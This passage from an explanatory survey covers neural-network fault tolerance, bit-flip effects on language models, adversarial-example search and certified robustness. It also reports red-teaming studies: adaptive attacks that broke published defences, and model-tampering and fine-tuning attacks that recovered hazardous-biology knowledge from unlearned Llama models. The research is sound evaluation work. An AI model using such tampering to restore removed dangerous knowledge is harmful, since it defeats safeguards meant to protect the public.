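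Wurm's proof also relies on the network using some stored weights in two places, as convolutional layers do. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when each connection has its own weight, or when only one parameter can vary over a range. Both cases matter for faults.

As with the hardness results for inputs, a particular network may still be easy to verify. Worst-case hardness also applies only to methods that must settle every case, so it doesn't rule out enclosures. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) treats the weights at every layer as intervals and computes sound output bounds for all networks within them. This works best when the intervals are narrow, but covering a sign-bit flip in any number of weights would require each interval to span at least half the range of the number format. The output bounds would then probably be too loose to prove anything.

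*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that the hard cases are not rare coincidences that a little noise in the weights would remove. Even if small random noise changes every weight before verification starts, no sound and complete method is fast on average for all networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently.

### Faults that the proofs leave out

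BFAVerifier covers only stored weights and constants. A bit flip can also hit an *activation*, the temporary output of a neuron, and such a fault may affect only one run. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) assumes that neurons fail at random and output 0, and bounds the probability that the final error exceeds a limit. This bound is weaker than a worst-case proof and doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which neurons fail.

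Faults can also affect the program's instructions. The computer may then no longer carry out the calculation that the tool analysed, in which case a proof about the weights doesn't apply. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) cites work on defending a network's compiled code against bit flips.

The proofs also don't cover flips in several parameters at once. SymPoly can handle more than one uncertain weight, but the number of combinations grows too fast to check each separately, and Zhang and colleagues leave how to group them to future work. Separate flips in two weights also leave the network with two faults if the second happens before anyone repairs the first.

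This method cannot handle large language models. A model with a billion parameters has nearly 8,000 times as many as the largest network that Zhang and colleagues analysed in full. For the two ReLU networks with layers of 100 neurons, the first stage took about 34 minutes per task when the pixels could vary, or 17 milliseconds per parameter. At that speed, this stage would take more than six months for a billion parameters on the same GPU, for a single input region, and each calculation would also take longer in a larger network. The tool also does not compute bounds for a transformer's attention layers. For models of this size, researchers instead inject faults and measure the effects.

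## What do fault-injection experiments measure, and what do they miss?

Fault injection means deliberately damaging a system, or a simulation of it, and recording what happens. Researchers can do this with models far too large for proofs about bit flips, because each trial only requires running the model. However, the results are an inner approximation, since they show that certain faults are harmful but not what untested faults would do.

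### How a campaign works

A series of such trials, which engineers call a *campaign*, goes as follows:

1. Choose a fault model, such as "one bit flips in one stored weight".
2. List the faults it allows. A network with a million 8-bit weights has eight million possible single flips.
3. Pick a fault from the list, inject it and run the network on test inputs.
4. Compare the outputs with those of a fault-free run on the same inputs.
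5. Classify the outcome, restore the network and repeat.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts fault outcomes into four classes. A fault is *benign* if the output matches the fault-free run. It causes a *hang* if the program takes more than twice as long as usual, and a *detected error* if the hardware reports an error. Everything else is *silent data corruption*, where the output is wrong and the hardware reports nothing. Studies of classifiers often use a coarser test, counting a failure whenever the network's top answer changes, regardless of how much the change matters.

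The realism of an experiment depends on where researchers inject the faults, as Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) explain in *TreeFI*. Exposing a real chip to radiation is the most realistic method but requires a special facility. Simulating the chip's circuits is slow and requires the manufacturer's design. Most fault-injection studies of neural networks change numbers in software, which is cheap and works before the hardware exists. But this method produces only the kinds of error that somebody programmed into the software.

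### Where the faults come from

Cosmic rays, electrical noise and attackers can all flip bits in healthy hardware, but operators of large computing clusters now worry more about defective chips. Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for radiation-induced bit flips.

This adds up because training a large model keeps thousands of GPUs busy for months. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, and silent corruption caused roughly 1.4% of the failures. That is about one case every eight days. Google has observed a case every one to two weeks in its own clusters.

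The Chinese technology company ByteDance has published two reports. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that ran during 35 million GPU-hours of training. It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, which is also about one every eight days for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. But Meta's figure covers only corruption that interrupted training, and only 3 of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure. Meta may therefore have had several times as many cases as it noticed.

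Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year later, as the chips aged. Some GPUs went wrong only for particular operations or ranges of input values. When the researchers replayed the work that had triggered an alarm, errors occurred in anywhere from every replay to one in 100 million. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

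Such faults are hard to tell apart from software problems. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved model. The *loss*, the error that training tries to reduce, jumped at different points in six of them, while two others showed nothing unusual. Detailed measurements can also hide a fault. On two GPUs, the error rate fell when researchers added them, apparently because they changed the timing of the computation.

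These reports fit poorly with the usual fault model, a single random bit flip. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues found came from lasting defects and recurred on the same GPUs. To see what errors such defects produce, Tung and colleagues simulated the circuits of a data-centre GPU with one logic signal stuck at 0 or 1. They ran 63 small programs, using more than three million hours of simulator time. About half of the corrupted values had become 0. Another 48% were wrong but ordinary numbers, and only 1% were infinite or "not a number", the code that computers use for an undefined result. Fewer than 40% of the values with flipped bits had only one flipped bit. These results apply to permanent defects, so the single-flip model may still suit errors caused by radiation and errors in stored weights. But an experiment that injects only single flips leaves out most of the errors that Tung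 and colleagues saw.

Researchers can avoid choosing a fault model by using hardware that is already faulty. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained on healthy machines with models trained on machines that a cloud operator had taken out of service for silently corrupting data. The faults are real, but the study covers only defects that someone had already caught.

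### How many injections are enough?

A language model with a billion 8-bit weights has eight billion possible single flips, too many to inject one by one. Researchers therefore inject a random sample, and use a standard formula to decide how large it should be:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1)/(t²p(1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, p is the expected failure rate, and t depends on the confidence level (2.576 for 99%). Since nobody knows p in advance, the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. The formula also applies outside hardware. *Understanding the Nature of System-Related Issues in Machine Learning Frameworks* (2020) uses a nearly identical one to decide how many software issue reports to read.

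For a very large N, the formula approaches t²p(1 − p)/e². With a 1% margin and 99% confidence, this is 2.576² × 0.25 / 0.01², or about 16,600 injections. The size of the network hardly affects this number. A list of 100,000 faults requires about 14,200 injections, and a list of eight billion requires about 16,600.

The sample gives an estimate of the average. If 2% of the injected faults cause a failure, the share among all possible faults is very probably between 1% and 3%. But the worst fault may be missing from the sample. Suppose that one bit in a billion is catastrophic. The chance that 16,600 random injections all miss such bits is

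(1 − 10⁻⁹)^16,600 ≈ 0.99998

or about 99.998%. The model with eight billion bits would contain eight catastrophic ones, and the campaign would almost certainly find none of them. A 95% chance of finding at least one would take about 2.5 billion different injections.

This may not matter much for a single accidental flip, because the flip is just as unlikely to hit one of those eight bits. It matters more when many bits flip at once or when thousands of machines run the same model for years, and most when an attacker chooses which bit to flip.

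Researchers can also look for severe faults by using *importance sampling*, which samples more heavily where a fault is likely to affect the output. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) used this method to find critical faults with up to 15 times the precision of uniform sampling. Because such a sample overrepresents severe faults, its raw failure rate overestimates the average.

### Estimating the average with fewer injections

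A campaign usually needs a separate estimate for each layer and bit position, so even a small network can require hundreds of thousands of injections. TreeFI, the method of Bires and colleagues, reduces this number by accounting for the original value, which affects what a bit flip does. In 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the same bit changes 0.078125 to 2.7 × 10³⁷ and 3 to almost 0.

TreeFI divides the values in each layer into ranges where flipping a given bit has a similar effect. It samples more from ranges that are common and whose outcomes are harder to predict. It then combines the failure rates, weighting each range by how often its values occur in normal operation.

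To check TreeFI, the researchers injected all 9.4 million possible single-bit flips in the activations of ResNet8, a small image classifier, using 5,000 test images. TreeFI identified the same bits and layers as most vulnerable with only 34,934 injections, which took 28 minutes. Two earlier sampling methods needed 740,354 and 979,021 injections and took between seven and ten hours. TreeFI's average errors stayed within the 1% target, and they were smaller than those of the earlier methods in the most failure-prone layers and bit positions.

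TreeFI's accuracy depends on two settings that control how it distributes its samples. The researchers tried 88 combinations, and 28 of them missed the 1% target for at least one layer and bit position. The failures were concentrated among settings that put too many samples into a few ranges. The researchers recommend moderate settings, but they could recognise the bad ones only because they knew the exact answer for ResNet8.

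Across five networks, TreeFI needed 45 times fewer injections on average than the first of the earlier methods for faults in activations. The largest reduction, a factor of 72, was on a vision transformer for which an exhaustive check was infeasible. For faults in weights, the reduction was smaller, a factor of between 6 and 18, and the researchers compared TreeFI only with other sampling methods. They tested only single bit flips in 32-bit numbers and say that realism was not their aim. TreeFI reduces the number of injections a campaign needs, but the result is still an average over the faults on the list.

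### Rare severe faults in language models

In language models, the average effect of faults can look harmless even when a few faults are disastrous. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested OPT-125M, a small language model, by flipping each bit of its main weights with a probability of 0.03%. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Most of the 500 trials stayed close to the normal value, but 26 (5.2%) passed the failure threshold of 100, and the worst reached 6,442.

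Each trial flips around 200,000 bits in a model of this size, and a failure could have required a combination of flips. So Liu and Chen traced representative failures to their causes and found single bits that could reproduce the collapse alone. If each of the 26 failures came from one such bit, roughly one bit in four million is catastrophic, or fewer than 200 in the whole model. A sample of 16,600 single flips would miss all of them more than 99% of the time.

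Liu and Chen also ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models, with the same flip probability.

| Model | Bits flipped per trial | Failed trials (of 1,000) | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

The last two models are about the same size and received about as many flips, yet one failed 34 times as often as the other. One model's result is therefore a poor predictor of another's. The test was deliberately harsh, and the failure rates would be much lower if only a few bits flipped.

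Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, flipped one bit at a time in three language models whose normal perplexity is between 8 and 14. They took 64 bits from the lists produced by each of five published selection methods, so their results apply to selected faults, not random ones. Of the 320 flips in each model, 69 raised perplexity to at least 1,000 in Llama-2-7B and 58 did so in Mistral-7B, but only 3 did in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers suspect that Gemma-2 is less vulnerable partly because it has fewer extreme activations, but they have not tested this.

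The researchers then flipped the same bits in *vision-language models*, which answer questions about images and use one of these language models as a component. In each of the three built on Llama-2-7B, 79 of the 320 flips cut accuracy by at least half, compared with only 2 in Llama-2-7B itself. Some of this difference probably comes from the tests. The language model answered multiple-choice questions with four options, so it could score about 25% by guessing, which is more than half its normal score of 47.1%. The vision-language models had to produce their own answers, so a broken one can score close to zero.

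Accuracy can also hide the damage from flips that make a model give the same answer to more than half of the questions. In Llama-2-7B, at least 14 such flips lowered accuracy by less than a tenth, so a campaign that compares only accuracy would class them as almost benign.

### Error-correcting memory

*Error-correcting memory* stores a few check bits with each piece of data. The common version can correct one flipped bit and detect two. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (Raji, Zaree and Soroush, 2025) adds a rule that sets a weight to zero if the code detects two flips in it. The rule was tested on LeNet, a digit classifier with about 80,000 weights. When each bit had a 10% chance of flipping, accuracy was more than 300% higher than with the code alone. The extra circuits take up 47.5% more area.

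The code cannot handle three or more flips in one weight and may "correct" the wrong bit. If each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, about a fifth of 16-bit weights will have that many flips. Ordinary memory faults are far rarer, so the bigger gap in practice is that the code protects stored data but not the circuits that compute with it. On the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the number of memory errors the code recorded did not correlate with silent corruption. Lei and colleagues also found a single flipped bit in GPU memory that the code should have caught but did not.

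### Checksums

Operators can detect computing errors by running everything twice, or correct them by running everything three times, but this doubles or triples the cost. A checksum is much cheaper. If a layer multiplies a matrix A by a matrix B, then

(AB)1 = A(B1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so that multiplying by it adds up each row. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these also gives 41 and 93. If a fault changes the 50 to 58, the second row adds up to 101 and the mismatch reveals the error.

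Rounding causes small mismatches even on healthy hardware, so AEGIS, a tool by Lei and colleagues, computes its checksums in 32-bit precision. With a 16-bit format, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for the tool to detect them as reliably. AEGIS also repeats suspicious computations when the GPU would otherwise be idle and checks that the results match exactly. It does the same check on results that training already computes twice for other reasons.

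AEGIS slowed ByteDance's training by 0.86%. In a separate test on eight machines with known faults, it detected all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests detected two. This comparison puts the manufacturer's tests at a disadvantage, because the GPUs had to pass such tests earlier to be in use at all.

To limit overhead, AEGIS checks only a sample of the matrix multiplications during production. It also skips some smaller operations, and other checks found one faulty GPU that had caused an error there. This kind of checksum also can't detect a weight that was already wrong in memory, because both calculations use the same wrong matrix B.

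Finding a damaged weight requires a comparison with something recorded earlier. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reviews several ways to do this. One replaces the least important bit of each weight in a vision transformer with a *parity bit*, chosen so that the weight has an even number of 1s, and sets the weight to zero if the count becomes odd. This kept accuracy above 85% with up to two flips per 100,000 bits, but it misses two flips in the same weight because the count stays even. Another method, LM-Fix, runs a language model on a fixed test input and compares the result with a stored one. It needs up to 5% more memory and can miss faults in parts of the model that the test input doesn't use.

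### Clamping of values

*Clamping* forces every number into a set range, so a fault can't produce an enormous value. Meta uses a version called gradient clipping, which limits the size of the adjustments training makes to the weights. It adds little computation and can stop an undefined value from spreading through the cluster, though Meta notes that it may introduce partial errors.

Clamping doesn't correct wrong values inside the allowed range. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, half of the corrupted values were zeros, and flips were least common in the exponent bits, which can change a number the most. Clamping would probably have left most of those errors uncorrected. Small errors can also do lasting damage in training. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some large deviations fade as training continues, while other errors bias later updates and leave persistent damage.

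### Making weights less sensitive

If a weight is wrong by some amount, the error in the layer's output is that amount times the activation that the weight multiplies. Transformers have a few activations that are far larger than the rest, which is how one bit can ruin a whole model. Liu and Chen spread these large activations out with a rotation, a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix. If X holds the activations and W the weights, then

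XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

so the layer's output stays the same, apart from rounding. A large activation that the rotation spreads evenly over 1,024 positions has only 1/32 of its original size at each of them.

The following table compares this defence, called RoR, with others. The random trials are those on the four larger models above. In the targeted trials, a search algorithm chose which bits to flip in eight models, up to a total of 100 flips.

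| Defence | Failed random trials (of 4,000) | Targeted flips before perplexity passed 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 2 to 18 |
| FaR (rewires vulnerable connections) | 0 | at most 46 |
| RADAR (suppresses groups of weights whose checksum is wrong) | 4,000 | at most 100 |
| QuaRot-Had (a rotation designed for quantisation) | 0 | 40, 43 and 80 in three models, over 100 in five |
| RoR | 0 | 79 and 99 in two models, over 100 in six |

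The random trials averaged more than one flip per group of weights, so RADAR suppressed much of the model and failed every trial. It did better against small numbers of targeted flips, which are closer to what it was designed for.

None of the four defended models failed in the random trials, but for three of them this is weak evidence that the defence works. Without it, those three failed only once or twice in 1,000 trials, so a defence with no effect could easily have had no failures either. The benefit is clear only for Qwen2.5-7B, where failures fell from 34 to 0. The targeted trials are more informative, although a different search might have found more damaging bits.

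RoR increases weight storage by 0.1% to 0.6%, and it slows prompt processing by 5% to 14% and token generation by 0.5% to 10%. Liu and Chen tested it only against bit flips in the main weight matrices, not in the embedding tables, the normalisation layers, the data that describe the rotation, or the step sizes of the quantised weights. One flip in a step size can change a whole group of weights.

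## What does a search for adversarial inputs establish?

Testing a network with random faults and inputs rarely finds the most harmful bit to corrupt or the most harmful input. An attacker doesn't choose at random, so researchers also test networks by searching for an adversarial input.

If the search succeeds, it produces a *witness*, a single input that proves the unsafe set is reachable. As with a verifier's counterexample, anyone can check it by running the system. A failed search shows only that the inputs it tried are safe, and it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For example, a small colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can move up or down by up to 8 steps, the image has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions.

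A failed search is a proof only if the search is complete. Branch and bound is complete because it rules out whole groups of inputs without running them one by one. Bak and Tran's backward search of the rounded ACAS Xu system is also complete, because rounding left the network with finitely many possible inputs.

A counterexample proves something only about the system that failed. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a counterexample found in a simplified model may not be one for the actual system and has to be checked there. Similarly, a crash in a simulator shows only that the simulated vehicle can crash.

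Searches and proofs limit the same quantity from opposite sides. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls this quantity the *maximal safe radius*, the largest change to an input that is certain to leave the network's decision the same. If a tool proves that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters the decision, and an attack succeeds with a change of 5/255, the radius lies between those two values. A better proof or a better attack can narrow that range.

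### Following the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers use the same mathematics as training. Training computes the *gradient*, a list of how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the pixels instead. It then changes the pixels slightly to increase the error, keeps them within the allowed limits, and repeats.

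The one-dimensional system from the first section, x' = x/2 + w, shows why this beats random testing. Starting from 0, its state after three steps is

x₃ = w₁/4 + w₂/2 + w₃

Increasing any of the three disturbances increases x₃, so the gradient leads straight to the worst case, which random testing almost always misses.

Networks are harder to search because their gradients change from place to place and can vanish. Take the one-neuron network y = ReLU(x − 0.9), with x between −1 and 1 and the unsafe set y ≥ 0.05. For every x below 0.9, the output and gradient are both 0, so the search has no direction to follow. Only a start in the top 5% of the range leads to x = 1, which gives the unsafe output 0.1. Twenty random starts all miss that part of the range with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Interval bounds give the exact output range, [0, 0.1], without a search, and this range overlaps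 the unsafe set.

Researchers therefore combine several attacks. The usual test for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes as an ensemble of four methods that is widely accepted as a strong evaluation. One of the four doesn't use gradients.

### Searching over disturbance sequences

In a control system, a failure usually takes a series of disturbances over many steps. Falsification tools simulate the system and score each run by how close it came to the unsafe set:

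ρ(w) = min l(ξ(t; x₀, w)), over all times t up to the horizon

Here w is the whole disturbance sequence, and ξ and l are the state and the distance to the unsafe set, as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The tool searches for a w that minimizes ρ(w), and a value of 0 or less is a failure. The smallest possible ρ(w) is V from that method, so each simulated run gives an upper bound on V for its starting state, without needing a grid.

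Some tools choose a complete disturbance sequence before each run. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) explains that other tools extend runs a little at a time, growing a tree of diverging trajectories to search for a branch that ends in failure.

Searching for the most likely failure is sometimes more useful than searching for the closest approach to danger. An oncoming car can always swerve into another car's lane at the last moment, so a collision is nearly always reachable, whatever the other car's software does. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues therefore look for the most likely failure. They use reinforcement learning to train a program that picks the disturbances, and reward it for causing failures with probable ones. They applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes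 ACAS Xu, and reported the failures to its developers. The simulator was too complicated for the search to control every disturbance directly, so the search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators instead, according to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020).

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while sensor noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The researchers first drew the noise at random, and the truck never collided in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. The same kind of test had produced collisions in 40.1% of runs with a simple driver model common in academic work.

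They then tried two guided searches, each trained on 1,000 runs and evaluated on 300 more. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of the evaluation runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous noise sequences found so far, caused nine collisions.

The searches chose the noise in order to cause crashes, so neither figure estimates how often the truck would crash. The random runs are better for estimating that rate. If the noise model is right, 2,000 runs without a collision put the rate in this scenario below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. But they couldn't rule out a collision, and the guided searches proved that one was possible in the simulator.

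How much this matters depends on how likely the noise is. In the study, the noise came from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so even enormous errors are possible in principle. The logarithm of the noise's probability density averaged −2,870 in the adaptive stress testing collisions and −1,491 in the others, a huge difference on a logarithmic scale. Warner and colleagues describe the nine less frequent collisions as about as likely as ordinary random runs. These nine are probably the more useful finding. The planner was at fault in five of them, and in the other four the truck's brakes could not have prevented the collision.

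A search can also find many failures that reflect only a few different problems. Warner and colleagues note that adaptive stress testing tends to find one pattern and repeat it. When they grouped 300 failures from this method by the shape of the noise, they found three main patterns.

### The gap between attack and proof

For a classifier, the two approaches give limits on the *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every allowed change:

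accuracy certified by proof ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A common benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and allows each colour value to change by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range. For each network, the RobustBench leaderboard records the lowest accuracy under any known attack. As of April 2026, the highest of these accuracies was 73.71%. In the comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), the highest accuracy certified by proof is 40.39%.

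The following table gives the figures for several networks. The first two come from RobustBench and the others from Melis and colleagues.

| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified by proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0% (follows from the attack) |
| Leaderboard's best, trained on attacked images | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| Seven-layer network, trained on attacked images | 73.55% | 41.99% | none of 10 images tried |
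| Same design, trained to be provable | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

The 73.71% and the 40.39% belong to different networks, so they aren't upper and lower bounds on the robust accuracy of either one. SortNet is designed so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the winning class's score leads every other score by more than twice that change, the label can't switch, which makes robustness easy to prove. But SortNet labels only 54.84% of the unaltered images correctly, and even a perfect verifier could not certify more than that.

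The source of the gap is clearer for the ReLU networks. The leaderboard's best network and the best certified ReLU network are 37.9 points apart. About 31.7 of those points separate the leaderboard network from the seven-layer network trained on attacked images. The leaderboard network is much larger, and its developers also trained it on 300 million synthetic images. Accuracy under attack fell another 5.3 points when Melis and colleagues trained the same seven-layer design to be provable. Only the last 0.85 points are the difference between accuracy under attack and proven accuracy on a single network. This breakdown is approximate because the attack figures are upper limits.

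Those 0.85 points are about 85 of the 10,000 test images. For each, either the attack missed an adversarial input, or none exists and the verifier couldn't prove it in time. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists gaps of 0.1 to 0.4 points for three other networks trained to make their robustness provable. The robust accuracy of such networks is therefore known almost exactly, but it is low.

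For networks trained only on attacked images, the bracket is very wide. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that verifiers can't certify such networks in reasonable time, despite steady progress. Melis and colleagues ran a verifier on their network for ten images, allowed 1,000 seconds for each, and certified none. They report the certified accuracy as roughly zero, but ten images are too few to establish that. A verifier that could certify 10% of images would still fail on every image in a random sample of ten about 35% of the time.

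### Attacks adapted to the defence

Accuracy measured under attack has often greatly overestimated robustness, because many defences stop a particular search from finding adversarial inputs without removing those inputs. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made gradients useless to an attacker, much like the flat stretch of ReLU(x − 0.9). The researchers designed attacks around each of these defences and broke six completely and the other partly.

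Developers then began to test their own defences with adapted attacks, but often not well enough. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose developers had attempted such tests. Tramèr's team chose the 13 as instructive examples, so the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail.

In a more recent case from RobustBench, a method called MeanSparse adds an extra operation to the leaderboard's best network. This appeared to increase accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the extra operation reduced it to 73.10%, 0.6 points below the original network's AutoAttack score. Bunzel still lists the modified network as the most robust on this benchmark. A 2020 defence that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 7.40% when researchers ran one of AutoAttack's own searches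 with 30 restarts. An adapted attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% on another network with this defence.

Fixed attacks seem more reliable for networks whose only defence is training on attacked images. RobustBench lists about a dozen results in which developers added another attack to AutoAttack, and accuracy fell by at most 0.13 points. This suggests that the published figures for such networks may be close to their true accuracy under attack, although the added attack was also a gradient-guided search and could miss the same adversarial inputs. A new attack can lower a certified accuracy only if the verification was wrong.

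Defences for language models have a similar record. Che, Casper and colleagues found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that none of the defences they tested withstood every attack.

### Testing with more access than an attacker has

Che and colleagues propose testing language models with a safety margin, much as engineers design buildings to carry several times the load they expect. An evaluator who can also change a model's weights or activations has more power than an attacker who can only send it text. A model that stays safe under such *model tampering* may also withstand text attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Tampering is also a direct threat to models with published weights, because anyone can alter those weights.

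The researchers tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The versions came from eight methods of *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge of hazardous biology. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure the knowledge that remained, then tried to recover the rest with five input attacks and six tampering attacks.

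The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. The best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. The strongest input attack on each version raised its score to 27–39%, while the strongest tampering attack raised it to 36–71%. The version that best resisted tampering had lost much of its ability to write fluent text.

*Fine-tuning* means training a model a little further on new examples. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. To simulate unforeseen attacks, the researchers also used input attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the team didn't know the details of these attacks. Fine-tuning matched or exceeded them on 60 of the 65 versions.

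Some milder forms of tampering better predicted which versions were vulnerable. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text and deleting some of the weights both correlated with the success of input attacks, though less strongly for the institute's attacks. When the researchers predicted the worst input attack from the results of four other attacks, their predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.77 using input attacks alone and at 0.83 when the four could include tampering.

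This evidence is useful, but the 65 versions are far from independent, because they all come from one base model and 64 of them are snapshots from eight training runs. Che and colleagues also tested nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than input attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two. *TamperBench* (2026) has since brought tampering attacks and defences into one toolkit, which should make it easier to repeat such comparisons on other models.

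Tampering would give a true upper limit on input attacks if evaluators could find the worst possible result. Let I be the highest score that any input can produce from the unmodified model, and T the highest score when the evaluator may also change the model within set limits. Making no change is always allowed, so

I ≤ T

But evaluators don't know T. Their search finds a score t that is at most T and may be lower than I. This happened in the experiment, where an input attack did better than fine-tuning on one version and the institute's attacks did better on five. So a low score under tampering doesn't prove that every input is safe.

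The estimate can also be much too high. One unlearned version scored 28% under the best input attack and 66% under the best tampering attack, and nobody knows whether any input could produce a score near 66%. Fine-tuning may also teach a model something it no longer knew. Che and colleagues limited this possibility by using at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. Without such a limit, an evaluator could retrain almost any model to give the forbidden answers and would learn nothing about the original from the test.

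## What can be guaranteed from a sample of reachable states?

Random sampling can bound how often failures happen, whereas a search for failures can only prove that a failure is possible. Sampling needs only runs of the system or of a simulator, so it works even for systems far too complex to enclose. The guarantee is weaker than a proof because a small part of the reachable set may lie outside the estimate and contain unsafe states.

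### The setting

The analyst chooses a probability distribution for the starting states and disturbances, such as a uniform distribution over a box. Each run draws independently from this distribution and ends in some state δ. The analyst fits a simple set R̂, such as a box or an ellipsoid, to the end states. To cover a whole period of time, the analyst can fit a set for every step and count a run as outside if its state is outside that step's set at any step.

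The *violation probability* V(R̂) is the chance that a new run from the same distribution ends outside R̂. Nobody can observe this number directly, but a *PAC guarantee* (short for "probably approximately correct") limits it:

P( V(R̂) > ε ) ≤ β

Here ε is the limit on the violation probability, and β is the maximum chance that an unrepresentative sample makes that limit wrong. If an analyst repeated the whole procedure many times with ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, at most 5% of the resulting sets would miss more than 1% of new runs.

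Sampling also avoids the wrapping effect. In *Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems*, Ghosh and Duggirala (2021) drew the uncertain coefficients of linear systems at random and estimated the reachable set separately for each time step, so an overestimate at one step could not carry over into the next.

### Holdout testing

The simplest method reserves M fresh runs for testing a set that the analyst has already fitted. If the true violation probability is e, all M runs end inside the set with probability (1 − e)^M. Setting this equal to β gives the limit for a test without violations:

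ε = 1 − β^(1/M)

With 10,000 clean runs and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.0003. The same formula gave the 0.15% limit in the previous section, from 2,000 simulated truck runs without a collision. For small ε the formula is close to ln(1/β)/M, so a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs, or 95 years at one run per second.

Such a limit can be correct even though the system can reach the unsafe set. In the one-dimensional system from the first section, about one random run in ten thousand reaches that set, so 10,000 runs have a 38% chance of showing no violation. They would then give a limit of 0.0003, which is correct because the true probability is about 0.0001.

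If k of the M runs end outside, ε is the largest e that satisfies

Σ (M choose j) eʲ (1 − e)^(M−j) ≥ β, summed over j from 0 to k

ε is the highest violation probability at which so few violations would still be reasonably likely. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 138 of 1,500 test runs (9.2%) left the estimated set. With β = 10⁻⁹, ε was 14.4%.

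They also examined how to divide a budget of 3,000 runs between fitting and testing. They used an oscillator with two state variables and a simplified quadcopter with six, and again set β to 10⁻⁹.

| Runs for fitting | Runs for testing | ε for the oscillator | ε for the quadcopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 0.776 | 0.765 |
| 100 | 2,900 | 0.089 | 0.120 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
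| 2,900 | 100 | 0.214 | 0.187 |
| 2,990 | 10 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| 3,000 | none | 0.035 | 0.051 |

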